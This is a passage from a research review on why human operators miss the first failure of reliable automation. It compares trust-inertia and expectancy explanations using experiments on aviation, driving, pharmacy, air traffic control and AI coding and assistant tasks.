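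Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. On each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures and chose the one they thought they had seen before. After an automated aid recommended one of the two, they made a final choice, found out whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

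| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Trust fell more when participants gave up a right answer to follow the aid (5.0 points) than when they kept their right answer (3.7 points). It may also have fallen more than when participants and the aid had made the same mistake (4.2 points), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

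People seem to have partly forgiven an error that had no consequences for them. The aid was wrong all three times, so if trust were only an estimate of how often the aid is right, it should have fallen by the same amount each time. An operator who catches a failure in time might lose less trust than one who suffers the consequences, though the difference here was only about one point in a hundred.

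Participants' trust fell by four or five points after a failure, about as much as the estimate of the operator with the uniform prior, who counts every result equally. Over 40 trials with an aid that is right 80% of the time, her estimate of its reliability would fall by an average of 4.6 points after a failure and rise by 1.8 after a success. So participants' trust changed about as fast as the aid's record justified. The counting operator reacts more to failures than to successes because, when an aid usually works, a failure is further from what she expects than a success is. Researchers often call this pattern negativity bias, but she shows it without being biased.

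This agreement doesn't show how people react to a first failure after a long faultless run, because even the most reliable aid made about four errors in 40 trials. After 200 corrections without an error, a first failure would lower the counting operator's estimate by only half a point. If people's trust also followed the count in that case, it would barely fall.

Other evidence suggests that people often react to an error more strongly than a careful count of the automation's successes and errors would justify. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 licensed pharmacists checked photographs of pills against prescriptions. They did 100 trials with each of two versions of an AI aid, which was right about 79% of the time. After every trial, they learned whether the aid had been right and rated their trust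 in it.

Their ratings changed by an average of 15.8 points after an error and 3.0 points after a correct output. Those averages ignore the direction of each change, so erratic ratings inflate them. When direction is taken into account, ratings still fell by an average of between 9 and 18 points after an error in every condition. The counting operator's estimate would have fallen by about 2.5 points.

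The changes also got smaller as errors accumulated, by about 0.4 points with each further error, or 8 points over the 21 errors in a set of 100 trials. So the first errors a pharmacist saw probably moved trust the most. Trust ratings on neighbouring trials were still strongly correlated, but anyone who adjusts their previous opinion will produce correlated ratings, whether they adjust it by too little or too much, so the correlation isn't evidence of inertia.

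### A slow estimate and a fast one

A person can be slow to change their general opinion of the automation and still react sharply to its latest error. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared several models of how people learn an aid's reliability, using data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. The aid's reliability sometimes changed without warning.

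The students' estimates lagged behind these changes, but the latest result also had a large effect. The model that fitted best overall has two estimates. Both move towards 100% after a success and towards 0% after a failure, but one moves 1% to 4% of the way each time and the other 11% to 44%. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one if the two differ by enough, as though something about the automation might have changed.

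Suppose the operator in the engine example learns this way, and both of her estimates have reached 100%. In one group, whose aid was 90% reliable to begin with, the average settings were 3% for the slow estimate, 35% for the fast one, and a gap of 31 points for the switch. Using these numbers, her estimates would change as follows:

| Latest result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate she reports |
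|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run of successes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| First failure | 97% | 65% | 32 | 65% |
| One success | 97% | 77% | 20 | 97% |

A single failure lowers trust in the automation by a third, and a single success restores nearly all of it. But this result depends heavily on the model's settings. If an operator needed a gap of 33 points to switch, she would report 97% after the failure and seem hardly to have noticed it. The settings are also averages across people who learned in different ways. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning was the best fit for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition. A model that counted every result equally was the best fit for at most 9%.

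A similar mixture may explain why people's trust seems to change slowly on average. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. On average, their reported beliefs changed about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule.

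But 67% of the reports didn't change. Those that did changed by about 95% of the calculated amount. The more the result differed from what a participant had expected, the more likely the report was to change. A first failure after a long run without errors is about as surprising as a result can be, so it should be among the results most likely to produce a change.

The 95% figure makes the participants look somewhat better than they were, because it leaves out every trial on which they didn't respond. Biswas and colleagues also warn that a participant's belief may change even when the report doesn't, since the participant may round off small changes or tire of moving the slider. Still, the results raise the possibility that beliefs that seem to change slowly often stay the same for a while and then change suddenly.

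### Failures that nobody notices

In all of these experiments, participants found out after each trial whether the automation had been wrong. The operator in the engine example gets no such feedback. If she never sees the needle, the automation seems to her to have worked correctly for another minute, so her trust should stay high or even rise a little.

Averaging the trust ratings of operators who noticed a failure with those of operators who missed it can therefore be misleading. Suppose 100 operators all rate their trust at 80 before a failure. The 40 who notice it drop to 60, and the 60 who miss it rise to 81. The average falls by only 7.4 points, to 72.6, although trust fell by 20 points among the operators who had a reason to change it. Those who missed the failure now trust the automation 21 points more than those who noticed it. A researcher who measured trust only at the end might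 conclude that high trust had caused the misses, even though everyone started at the same level. Foroughi's participants' trust ratings diverged in this way.

An experiment with AI assistants shows how much changes in trust depend on people learning about the errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always for a wrong one.

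When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they relied on the helpful one 38% and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. Reliance generally started high and fell only when participants had evidence that the assistant was wrong.

Without feedback, someone who follows an assistant through five consecutive errors may not know about the errors, which is a simpler explanation than slow-changing trust. Participants had nothing like a gauge to check the assistant's answers against, only their own reasoning. In a preliminary test, people answered the same questions correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so participants who changed a right answer to a wrong one weren't necessarily ignoring good evidence.

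### One correct task later

If a noticed failure lowers trust and trust then recovers slowly, the failure should make people more careful for some time. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides slight evidence that the effect may be brief. Each of the 36 programmers completed two rounds of three tasks with the AI coding agent. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, contained a silent defect on another, and visibly failed the supplied checks on the third.

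Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects overall. They resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for some defects being harder to find than others.

Neither account of first-failure misses clearly predicted such a fast decline. Trust that takes many trials to recover shouldn't return after one correct task, and the counting operator would barely change her estimate. The two-speed learner fits better, because one success can return that person to the slow estimate. But participants didn't rate their trust after each task, so the results can't show whether trust recovered, expectancy fell again, or participants relaxed.

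The 11 tasks with a correct one in between came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The same experiment also provides evidence of a longer effect. Before the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Some said learning about their mistakes had made them check more thoroughly, though participants had also had more practice by then.

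Overall, participants resolved around 40% of silent defects, whether the defect came before or after the visible failure in a round. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the task order was the same in both rounds, so people who met the silent defect first in the second round had already seen a visible failure in the first.

Participants' confidence in their own solutions stayed high because they noticed nothing wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. But average confidence across all the silent-defect tasks, resolved or not, hardly changed in the second round, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though participants had seen their results by then. Their checking did improve, so confidence may be slower to change than behaviour.

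### When reliability changes gradually

Slow updating seems to better describe how people respond when automation gradually improves or worsens. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more orange or blue, with the colors split 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer each time. Its reliability fell from 100% to 50% over six blocks of 50 trials for one group, and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Participants learned the true answer after every trial and rated their trust after every ten.

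Trust didn't follow reliability in either direction. The group that began with reliable automation trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when its recommendations were no better than a coin toss. Both groups saw the assistant get 225 of its 300 recommendations right, so two people who counted every result equally would both have finished with an estimate of about 75%, having been almost 50 points apart after the first block. The participants' trust was therefore slower than a careful count, which makes this some of the best evidence for trust inertia. (The write-up isn't entirely consistent, since it reports no significant change over time but later says that trust decreased in both groups.)

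The group whose automation got worse also had a real first failure, after 50 faultless trials. But the ratings were ten trials apart, too far to show how the group reacted to it. If trust dropped sharply and recovered after a few successes, as it could for a two-speed learner, the next rating might have missed the drop.

Gradual decline may also be hard to detect because no single error is very surprising. A person used to one error in ten has little reason to react when the next error comes a bit sooner than usual. If people revise their opinions only after a big surprise, they might keep trusting automation that is slowly becoming less reliable. A first failure after a clean run is very surprising, provided that the operator sees it.

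Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, found that people who had experienced a period of low reliability kept giving lower estimates of reliability after the automation improved. Such slow-changing opinion would make operators too suspicious after the first failure, which could help explain why they catch later ones more often. The finding doesn't show that high estimates are equally slow to fall when reliability drops.

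### Ratings that fall while behaviour stays the same

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the pharmacists' trust ratings but not what the pharmacists did next. A defender of trust inertia could object that someone might report 15 points less trust and still use the automation exactly as before.

This objection has some support. In experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, a period of low reliability caused people's estimates of the automation's reliability to diverge from their acceptance of its advice. A third of Riley's pilots kept using automation throughout its failure, which may be another example, but nobody knows how much they still trusted it.

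Sometimes behaviour changes but ratings don't, which is the opposite of the pattern that would support the defence. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran a version of the colour task without feedback. Participants chose a colour, saw the automation's recommendation and could then change their answer. Their trust ratings stayed flat whether the automation was getting better or worse. But when it disagreed with them, they became more likely to switch to its answer as it improved and less likely as it deteriorated. These trends differed significantly between the two groups, although neither was significant by itself.

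This doesn't necessarily mean that their behaviour tracked the automation's reliability. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 75% of the time. If the automation is always right, its answer differs from hers only when she is wrong. If it is right half the time, whether or not she is, then she is right in three-quarters of the cases where their answers differ. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so she may switch to the automation's answer more often when it is reliable, even if she has learned nothing about its reliability.

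### Resistance before the rating

A better defence of the trust explanation is that trust may delay the operator's recognition of an error. Yang's participants and Kim's pharmacists learned from the experimenters that the automation had made an error, so they had little opportunity to explain it away. The engine operator has to infer the error from a rising needle, with no one to confirm it. Her trust could delay that conclusion past the deadline and then fall sharply as soon as she reached it, so a rapid drop in her trust ratings wouldn't rule out trust as a cause of the miss.

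Trust ratings that change quickly therefore count mainly against a simple version of the slow-changing trust account, in which people know the automation has failed but go on trusting it almost as much. If trust instead keeps people from recognising the failure, we need evidence from people who had signs of an error available and had to interpret them for themselves.

In 35 tasks, the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment produced evidence that could reveal the silent defect, and they failed to recognise what it meant in only five. Even if trust in the agent caused all five lapses, it would account for a small share of the 43 unresolved defects. But the programmers who produced revealing evidence had usually been looking for a specific kind of problem, so they may already have been less trusting than the rest. An operator who glances at a gauge has shown no such suspicion, and might be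 more likely to explain away what she sees.

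## Whether trust decides where operators look

The expectancy and trust-inertia accounts might describe parts of the same causal chain. A long run without failures raises an operator's trust, her trust makes her look at the gauges less, and she misses the first failure because she isn't looking. If so, a gaze record showing that she never looked wouldn't be evidence against the trust-inertia account.

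Trust could plausibly decide where operators look, because trusting and looking can substitute for each other. Lee and See write that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical, and an operator with a demanding tracking task can't observe much else. But the slow-changing trust explanation requires trust itself to reduce looking. Finding that trusting operators look less wouldn't establish this, because a record without failures could separately increase their trust and give them less reason to look.

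### Trusting people tend to look less

In two experiments with a simulated process plant, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) found that drivers who reported more trust in automated driving also checked on the automation less often. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, sorted 48 drivers by their trust ratings and let them watch videos in a driving simulator. The more trusting drivers paid more attention to the videos. Drivers also paid more attention to variety shows than to the news, so where they look depends partly on what else there is to look at.

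Muir and Moray also found that trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions. This fits poorly with the chain, in which a faultless run must raise trust before trust can make operators look less.

Later researchers divided trust into three parts. *Performance-based* trust rests on what the automation does, *process-based* trust on how it works, and *purpose-based* trust on why its designers built it. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, pooled three experiments and found that people with higher performance-based trust looked less at the automated task. Process-based and purpose-based trust showed no such correlation.

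The questionnaire that this group of researchers uses suggests why. The performance items ask whether the aid's advice is reliable and consistent, which is close to asking how often the aid is right. One of the purpose items asks whether people feel certain that the aid will help them even if they have no reason to expect it to work properly. That is much closer to trust that goes beyond the evidence, and it belongs to a part of trust that didn't correlate with looking. The pooled result therefore fits the expectancy account at least as well as it fits the chain. (Participants in a laboratory know little about why anyone built the aid, though, so their purpose ratings may have been mostly guesswork.)

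Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people track a target over three sessions while an alerting system, 70% reliable throughout, helped them monitor a second display. Over the sessions, performance-based trust rose and people looked at the second display less, as we would expect if trust reduces monitoring. But this is weak evidence that trust caused the change, because people also get better at both tasks with practice, get bored, and may learn to read the display in shorter glances.

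Trusting people may also scan differently. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalysed earlier data and found that people with higher performance-based trust moved their eyes among the displays less predictably. This is hard to read as neglect, because in Foroughi's experiment the people who caught the false alarm typically had a more complex scan. But the measure describes the order in which people look at the displays, and someone can look at them in a random order while hardly ever looking at one of them.

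### A link in about half the studies

Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) reviewed 22 articles on trust and looking. About half found that people with more trust looked less, and the rest found no relation.

An even split in the results is roughly what a modest but real relation would produce. If the true correlation between trust and looking were −0.3, an experiment with 40 people would find a statistically significant correlation only about 47% of the time. If there were no relation, only about one experiment in 40 would find a significant negative correlation by chance. Journals' preference for positive results may have inflated the share of significant results, but probably not from one in 40 to one in two. Still, a correlation of −0.3 would mean that differences in trust account for only 9% of the variation in looking.

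The result may also depend on which looks researchers count as monitoring. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust across manual* reports that among 34 drivers in a simulator, those with higher trust looked more often and for longer at the displays inside the car, especially a tablet. In the very similar simulator that Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, the tablet showed upcoming roadworks and how well the car was perceiving its surroundings. A driver who watches such a tablet is monitoring the automation through its own reports, and has to look at the road to see conditions directly. If trust shifts looks from the road to the tablet, researchers could find that it increases monitoring if they count looks at the tablet, or reduces it if they count only looks at the road.

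One older result contradicts the chain. In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh and colleagues (1993) had 24 non-pilots do the three flight tasks from the engine example, with the engine monitoring automated. They compared people who scored high and low on complacency potential, the tendency that starts Parasuraman and Manzey's loop of growing neglect. When the automation's reliability was constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%.

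Both the size and the direction of this difference are surprising. If the researchers split the 24 people evenly by score and by type of reliability, each percentage comes from about six people, so a few unusually alert high scorers could have produced the difference. Merritt and colleagues also describe complacency potential as similar to trust but distinct from it. A person may have a high opinion of cash machines and cruise control and still watch an unfamiliar simulator closely. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that people with a favourable attitude to automation are the ones who will miss its failures, though it doesn't show that trust improves monitoring.

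### Busy people who trust less

Looking might also affect trust. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, describe an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018). Undergraduates tracked a target by hand and monitored gauges with the help of an alerting system that was right 70% of the time. When tracking became harder, they looked at the gauges less and rated their trust in the system lower.

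Heavier workload lowered operators' trust in the automation. If trust controlled where they looked, they should then have looked at the automation more, but they looked at it less, presumably because they had to watch the tracking task. Trust could still have had a weak effect that was hidden by a stronger effect of workload. At each level of workload, the more trusting operators may have looked at the automation less than the others did.

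Sato and colleagues suggest that the looking came first. People who seldom looked at the gauges had too little information to judge the system properly, so they underrated it. But poor information doesn't always lower an opinion. Take two people who each hold their starting view of the system as firmly as if they had already seen it handle ten events. The pessimist starts by thinking that it is right 50% of the time, and the optimist 90%. The system is in fact right 70% of the time:

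| Events observed | Pessimist's estimate | Optimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 40 | 66% | 74% |

The less someone looks at the system, the closer their trust stays to its starting level. Looking less therefore leaves trust lower than it would otherwise be in people who underrated the system at first, and higher in people who overrated it. The explanation works only if most of the undergraduates underrated the system at first.

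In their own experiment, Sato and colleagues used instructions to change where people looked. They told half the participants to put the tracking task first and gave them a demanding target for it, while the other half got an easy target. As intended, the first group spent less time looking at the gauges, 10% compared with 14%. If looking less lowers trust, that group should also have given lower trust ratings. The data slightly favoured no difference in performance-based trust, by odds of 1.67 to 1, which is very weak evidence. With 17 people in each group, the experiment was probably too small to tell.

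Harder tracking lowered performance-based trust in the group with the easy target, from 45.5 to 40.4 on a scale from 5 to 60. In the group that put tracking first, average trust was 42.8 whether tracking was easy or hard. But there was no good evidence that the effect of workload on where operators looked differed between the groups, so a change in looking can't easily explain why trust fell in only one of them.

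A more mundane explanation is that some participants may have rated the aid lower because they performed worse when the tracking was hard, regardless of how often they had looked at the gauges. This is possible because all the items on the performance scale are about whether the aid helps the person perform well.

### Danger that changes both

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 drivers supervise an automated car in a simulator and let them watch YouTube. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, the car sometimes swerved slightly towards the lane marking, and the drivers believed half their pay depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.7 out of 7 in the first drive to 3.8 in the second, and the share of time the drivers spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

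Across these two drives, drivers monitored more when they trusted the automation less, but lower trust need not have caused the extra monitoring. A sensible driver looks at the road more in heavy rain whatever she thinks of the automation, because there is more to see and more to lose. In the SEEV model's terms, the rain and the money raised the value of looking at the road, and the swerves raised expectancy.

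In a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers rated their trust eight times during the drive, and the researchers measured monitoring minute by minute. Among the 20 drivers whose car swerved early on, trust dropped at once and then recovered gradually. Monitoring rose at once but fell back just as quickly. If low trust had kept the drivers watching the road, they should have continued until their trust recovered.

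The students in the spacecraft experiment did the opposite, and kept checking thoroughly as their trust in the aid recovered. Together the two experiments suggest that trust and looking are only loosely connected in the period after a failure. The driving result needs some caution, because Ebinger and colleagues inferred the different speeds from which successive changes were statistically significant, and they say that they can't tell whether trust and behaviour really recover differently. Nor were the big swerves a first failure for drivers who had noticed the small ones. (The researchers did tell them that each drive used a different version of the automation.)

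### What could be causing what

At least three causal orders would produce the same negative correlation between trust and looking. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing trust or looking separately, with the automation's record and the stakes held constant:

| What causes what | If trust goes up | If people look more |
|---|---|---|
| Trust reduces looking | Looking falls | Trust stays the same |
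| Looking reveals errors, which reduce trust | Looking stays the same | Trust falls |
| The automation's record, or the danger, changes both | Looking stays the same | Trust stays the same |

More than one of these may be true at once. In Lee and See's model, trust affects how people use the automation, their use affects what they learn about it, and what they learn affects their trust.

Sato's priority instruction tested the right-hand column, but the result was inconclusive. The middle column is harder to test because most ways of raising trust also change what people expect. Telling participants that the automation is excellent will make them trust it more and also expect fewer failures. Instructions about reliability, such as those Bowden and colleagues gave, have the same ambiguity. A better manipulation would raise trust for a reason unrelated to the failure rate, perhaps by telling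 people more about who built the system and why. *Automation to Autonomy* came close to this by presenting the same alerting system to some people as automation and to others as an autonomous agent. Trust rose and looking fell under both labels, so the label didn't separate trust from looking.

### Smoke detectors that stay silent

Another approach is to ask whether automation errors affect compliance and reliance by changing trust. Yamani, in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM*, illustrates the difference between compliance and reliance with a smoke detector. People comply with it by leaving the building when it goes off, and rely on it by staying when it is silent.

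Researchers use *mediation analysis* to test whether an effect occurs through trust. Suppose extra false alarms lower trust by 10 points and compliance by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that, among people whose systems make equally many errors, compliance is half a percentage point higher for each additional point of trust. The drop in trust then accounts for 10 × 0.5 = 5 of the 20 percentage points, and the other 15 have some other explanation. If trust were unrelated to compliance among people using the same system, it would account for none of the drop in compliance, however much the false alarms had lowered trust.

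In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and colleagues (2017) had 88 people do a flight task while a signalling system monitored for problems. The system was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. For some participants it was prone to false alarms and for others to misses. More false alarms made people comply less but didn't affect their reliance, and more misses made them rely less but didn't affect their compliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance. A Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, favoured the conclusion that trust did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance.

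Chancey's dissertation on the experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), reports that none of the three parts of trust mediated that effect. But in the high-risk group, process-based trust linked false alarms to reliance. Lee and See define trust in terms of vulnerability, so trust should matter more when people have something to lose, as few laboratory participants do.

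Yamani's group tested automation that was either perfect or 70% reliable, and trust again mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. A comparison of averages supports this without mediation analysis, since false alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts, but misses lowered reliance more. If trust controlled reliance, both kinds of error should have lowered reliance by similar amounts too.

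Even compliance doesn't always depend on trust. Wiczorek and Manzey varied how often an alarm was right and kept the system's other properties constant. Participants responded to the alarm more often when they thought it was more reliable, and the researchers found no sign that trust mediated the effect. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response*, measured trust partway through the session, before the behaviour it was supposed to explain. According to a thesis of the same title, trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often the 44 participants agreed with the system, but not its effect on how fast they reacted.

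These results matter for first failures because operators miss silent failures by relying on the system. The engine operator does nothing because no warning light has come on. If trust accounts for little of people's reliance on a silent system, raising or lowering her trust may not much change whether she checks the gauges. The system's misses seem to reduce reliance more directly, because people learn from them that silence doesn't mean all is well, which is a change in expectancy. Trust looks more useful for explaining commission errors.

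The argument has gaps. Reliance in these experiments means agreeing with the automation when it is silent, which someone can do with or without checking the raw data. Mediation analysis also depends on a correlation between trust and behaviour, and nobody has manipulated trust directly, so it shares the weakness of the gaze studies. Finally, researchers tested whether trust mediates the effect of errors, but operators haven't seen any errors before a first failure. To explain why they miss it, trust would have to mediate the effect of a long run without errors.

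A small study of professionals points to the same conclusion. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators automation that they could switch on for any of four tasks. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They handed over some tasks more readily than others, and when their workload was high, they followed more of the automation's prompts to switch it on. However, operators can leave automation switched on and still check it, and 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of trust.

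### Automation that fails every hundred seconds

Most of this evidence comes from automation that is right about 70% of the time. In the priority experiment by Sato and colleagues, the alerting system made 12 errors in each 20-minute block, or one every 100 seconds. Automation that unreliable would handle all twenty drifts in the engine example correctly in fewer than one in a thousand sessions. Participants learned almost immediately that the alerting system could fail, so any effect of trust on where they looked occurred in people who constantly expected errors.

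All 12 errors were also false alarms. A red light came on whenever a gauge went out of range, so participants had no need to look at the gauges before then. They took about three seconds to respond to each of the 40 alarms in a block, or roughly two of the twenty minutes (10%). They spent 11% to 13% of the time looking at the gauges. The comparison is rough, because some of those three seconds passed before they looked at the gauges, and they had more buttons to click afterwards. But a good part of the looking that researchers have correlated with trust may have been a response to alarms, whereas the engine operator's problem is that she doesn't look when there is no alarm.

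Trust may develop differently when automation is nearly perfect. In the experiment Yamani describes, trust grew over the session only in people whose automation made no errors. The chain depends on such growth, but trust may grow little in experiments where automation is 70% reliable. Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high, and his group has turned to studying people who monitor highly reliable automation.

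In a faultless run, looking also can't lower operators' trust by revealing errors, because there are none to find. If the more trusting operators still looked less, either trust reduced their looking or something else, such as a low expectation of failure, affected both. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could ask operators beforehand how likely a failure was, then compare those who gave the same answer but differed in trust.

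## Experiments that change expectations or make checking easier

Experimenters can change what operators expect, or how hard the automation is to check, and then see who catches the first failure. This gives better evidence of why operators miss it than correlations between trust and looking, which can't show cause.

### Telling people how reliable the automation is

In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) used instructions to change people's expectations without changing their experience. Participants managed simulated air traffic, some with automation that detected and resolved conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together). The instructions led participants to expect that the automation's reliability would either stay constant or vary. The automation missed one conflict, at a point when participants expected its reliability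 to be either high or low. They were better at detecting the missed conflict when they expected low reliability.

This is close to a direct test of expectancy. The automation had made no errors before the miss, so only the instructions gave some people a reason to be more suspicious than others.

An instruction about how often automation fails could still matter after a long run that contradicted it. Suppose one operator hears that the automation fails 20% of the time and another hears 2%, and each holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten trials. After the automation makes twenty corrections without a failure, their estimates fall to 6.7% and 0.7%. The first is still ten times the second, and would remain so however long the run lasted. If looking depends on the ratio between small probabilities, the instruction should keep having an effect.

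The experiment doesn't rule out trust as the explanation, because participants also trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability. Gao and Lee's equations show how this difference in trust alone could produce the result. The operator in the earlier example started with belief and trust at 1 and took over at the third step after the automation broke. If a warning lowers both starting values to 0.8 and nothing else changes, her preference for automatic control falls to −0.10 at the first step and −0.30 at the second. That is past the threshold of −0.27, so she takes over one step sooner. Her trust changes just as slowly in both cases, but with the warning it starts closer to the level at which she takes over. With twelve-second steps, she would act after 24 seconds instead of 36 and meet a thirty-second deadline that she would otherwise miss.

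There is some reason to doubt that trust was responsible. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, used a similar air traffic task and paused it every three minutes to ask 204 students how much they trusted the automation. Students went on to catch more of the automation's failures when their trust had been above their own average. However, an earlier experiment by Griffiths had found that people responded more slowly when their trust was higher than usual. The 204 students also met six failures each, and some may have trusted the automation more when they were coping well with the task.

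Bowden and colleagues also found that participants with automation reported a lower workload, but felt more disengaged and performed no better on the tasks that remained manual. They don't seem to have made much use of the attention they saved. This bears on Moray and Inagaki's defence of operators who rarely look at a reliable display, which is that these operators have better uses for their attention.

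A cleaner experiment would change what people expect without changing their trust. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* suggests a way to do this. Participants used an automated target-recognition system, and the researchers varied its false-alarm rate while keeping its overall reliability constant. Telling people the false-alarm rate raised their trust, and they trusted the system no less when the rate was high.

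An experimenter could tell two groups that the automation makes the same number of errors, but tell one that nearly all of them are false alarms and the other that nearly all are misses. The two groups might trust the automation equally, but only the second would have much reason to check for problems when there was no alarm. If more people in the second group caught a first failure that raised no alarm, it would be hard to attribute the difference to trust.

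### Meeting the first failure in training

Another way to change expectations is to let people see the automation fail before it matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this with a warning in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They used a version of the spacecraft life-support simulation described earlier, in which an aid raises an alarm when something breaks and then offers a diagnosis. Students had to click on each raw reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds.

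The 23 engineering students first practised finding faults without the aid. The experimenters then told them all that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and the experimenters gave feedback to ensure these students knew about both misses. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

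| | Warning only | Warning and misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the first miss in the test | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to catch the second miss in the test | 22% | 18% |

The groups were small (the percentages for the first miss represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), but a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

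The first miss in the test was a true first failure for the students who had only the warning, while the others had already had theirs in training, where it did no harm. After one miss, the warning-only students caught up almost completely, which is hard to explain if students set their expectations by counting past outcomes. By the uniform-prior formula, the warning-only students should have put the chance of a miss at 4.8% before the first one in the test and 8.3% before the second. The others should have put it at 14% and then 17%. Their estimate should still have been about twice as high before the second miss, yet the two groups did about equally well.

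Seeing a first failure therefore seems to have mattered more than the failure rate. The experimenters had already told these students that the aid could fail, so seeing it fail apparently taught them something the warning had not.

On the expectancy account, students who had met misses in training did better because they looked at the raw data more. They did look more, but probably not enough more to explain the improvement. If each reading a student opens has the same small chance of exposing the fault, and students with only a warning miss it 80% of the time, opening 32% more readings would reduce that only to about 74%, still far above 18%. Even the students with only a warning opened a reading about every four seconds, so they were hardly ignoring the raw data. Students who caught the first miss had not been opening significantly more readings than those who didn't.

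Much of the benefit must have come from which readings the students opened or how they interpreted them. Low expectancy could explain part of this, since people are slower to notice what they don't expect. The students who had experienced misses had also practised recognising a fault without an alarm. Or perhaps some of the warned students saw an odd value, heard no alarm and concluded that nothing was wrong, as the trust-inertia account describes. The researchers recorded clicks but not trust ratings, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

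Students who experienced misses in training treated the aid's diagnoses no differently from those who did not. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. This is evidence against a general attitude of trust in the aid.

An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse. Students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked at the raw data no more often when the aid gave no alarm. If an error lowered trust in the aid as a whole, both kinds of checking should have increased. Muir and Moray had found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another, so whether it spreads may depend on the system. People could also trust an aid's alarms and its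 diagnoses to different degrees, as Bahner and colleagues suggest. But if trust falls only for the kind of error a person has encountered, lower trust is very hard to distinguish from expecting that kind of error.

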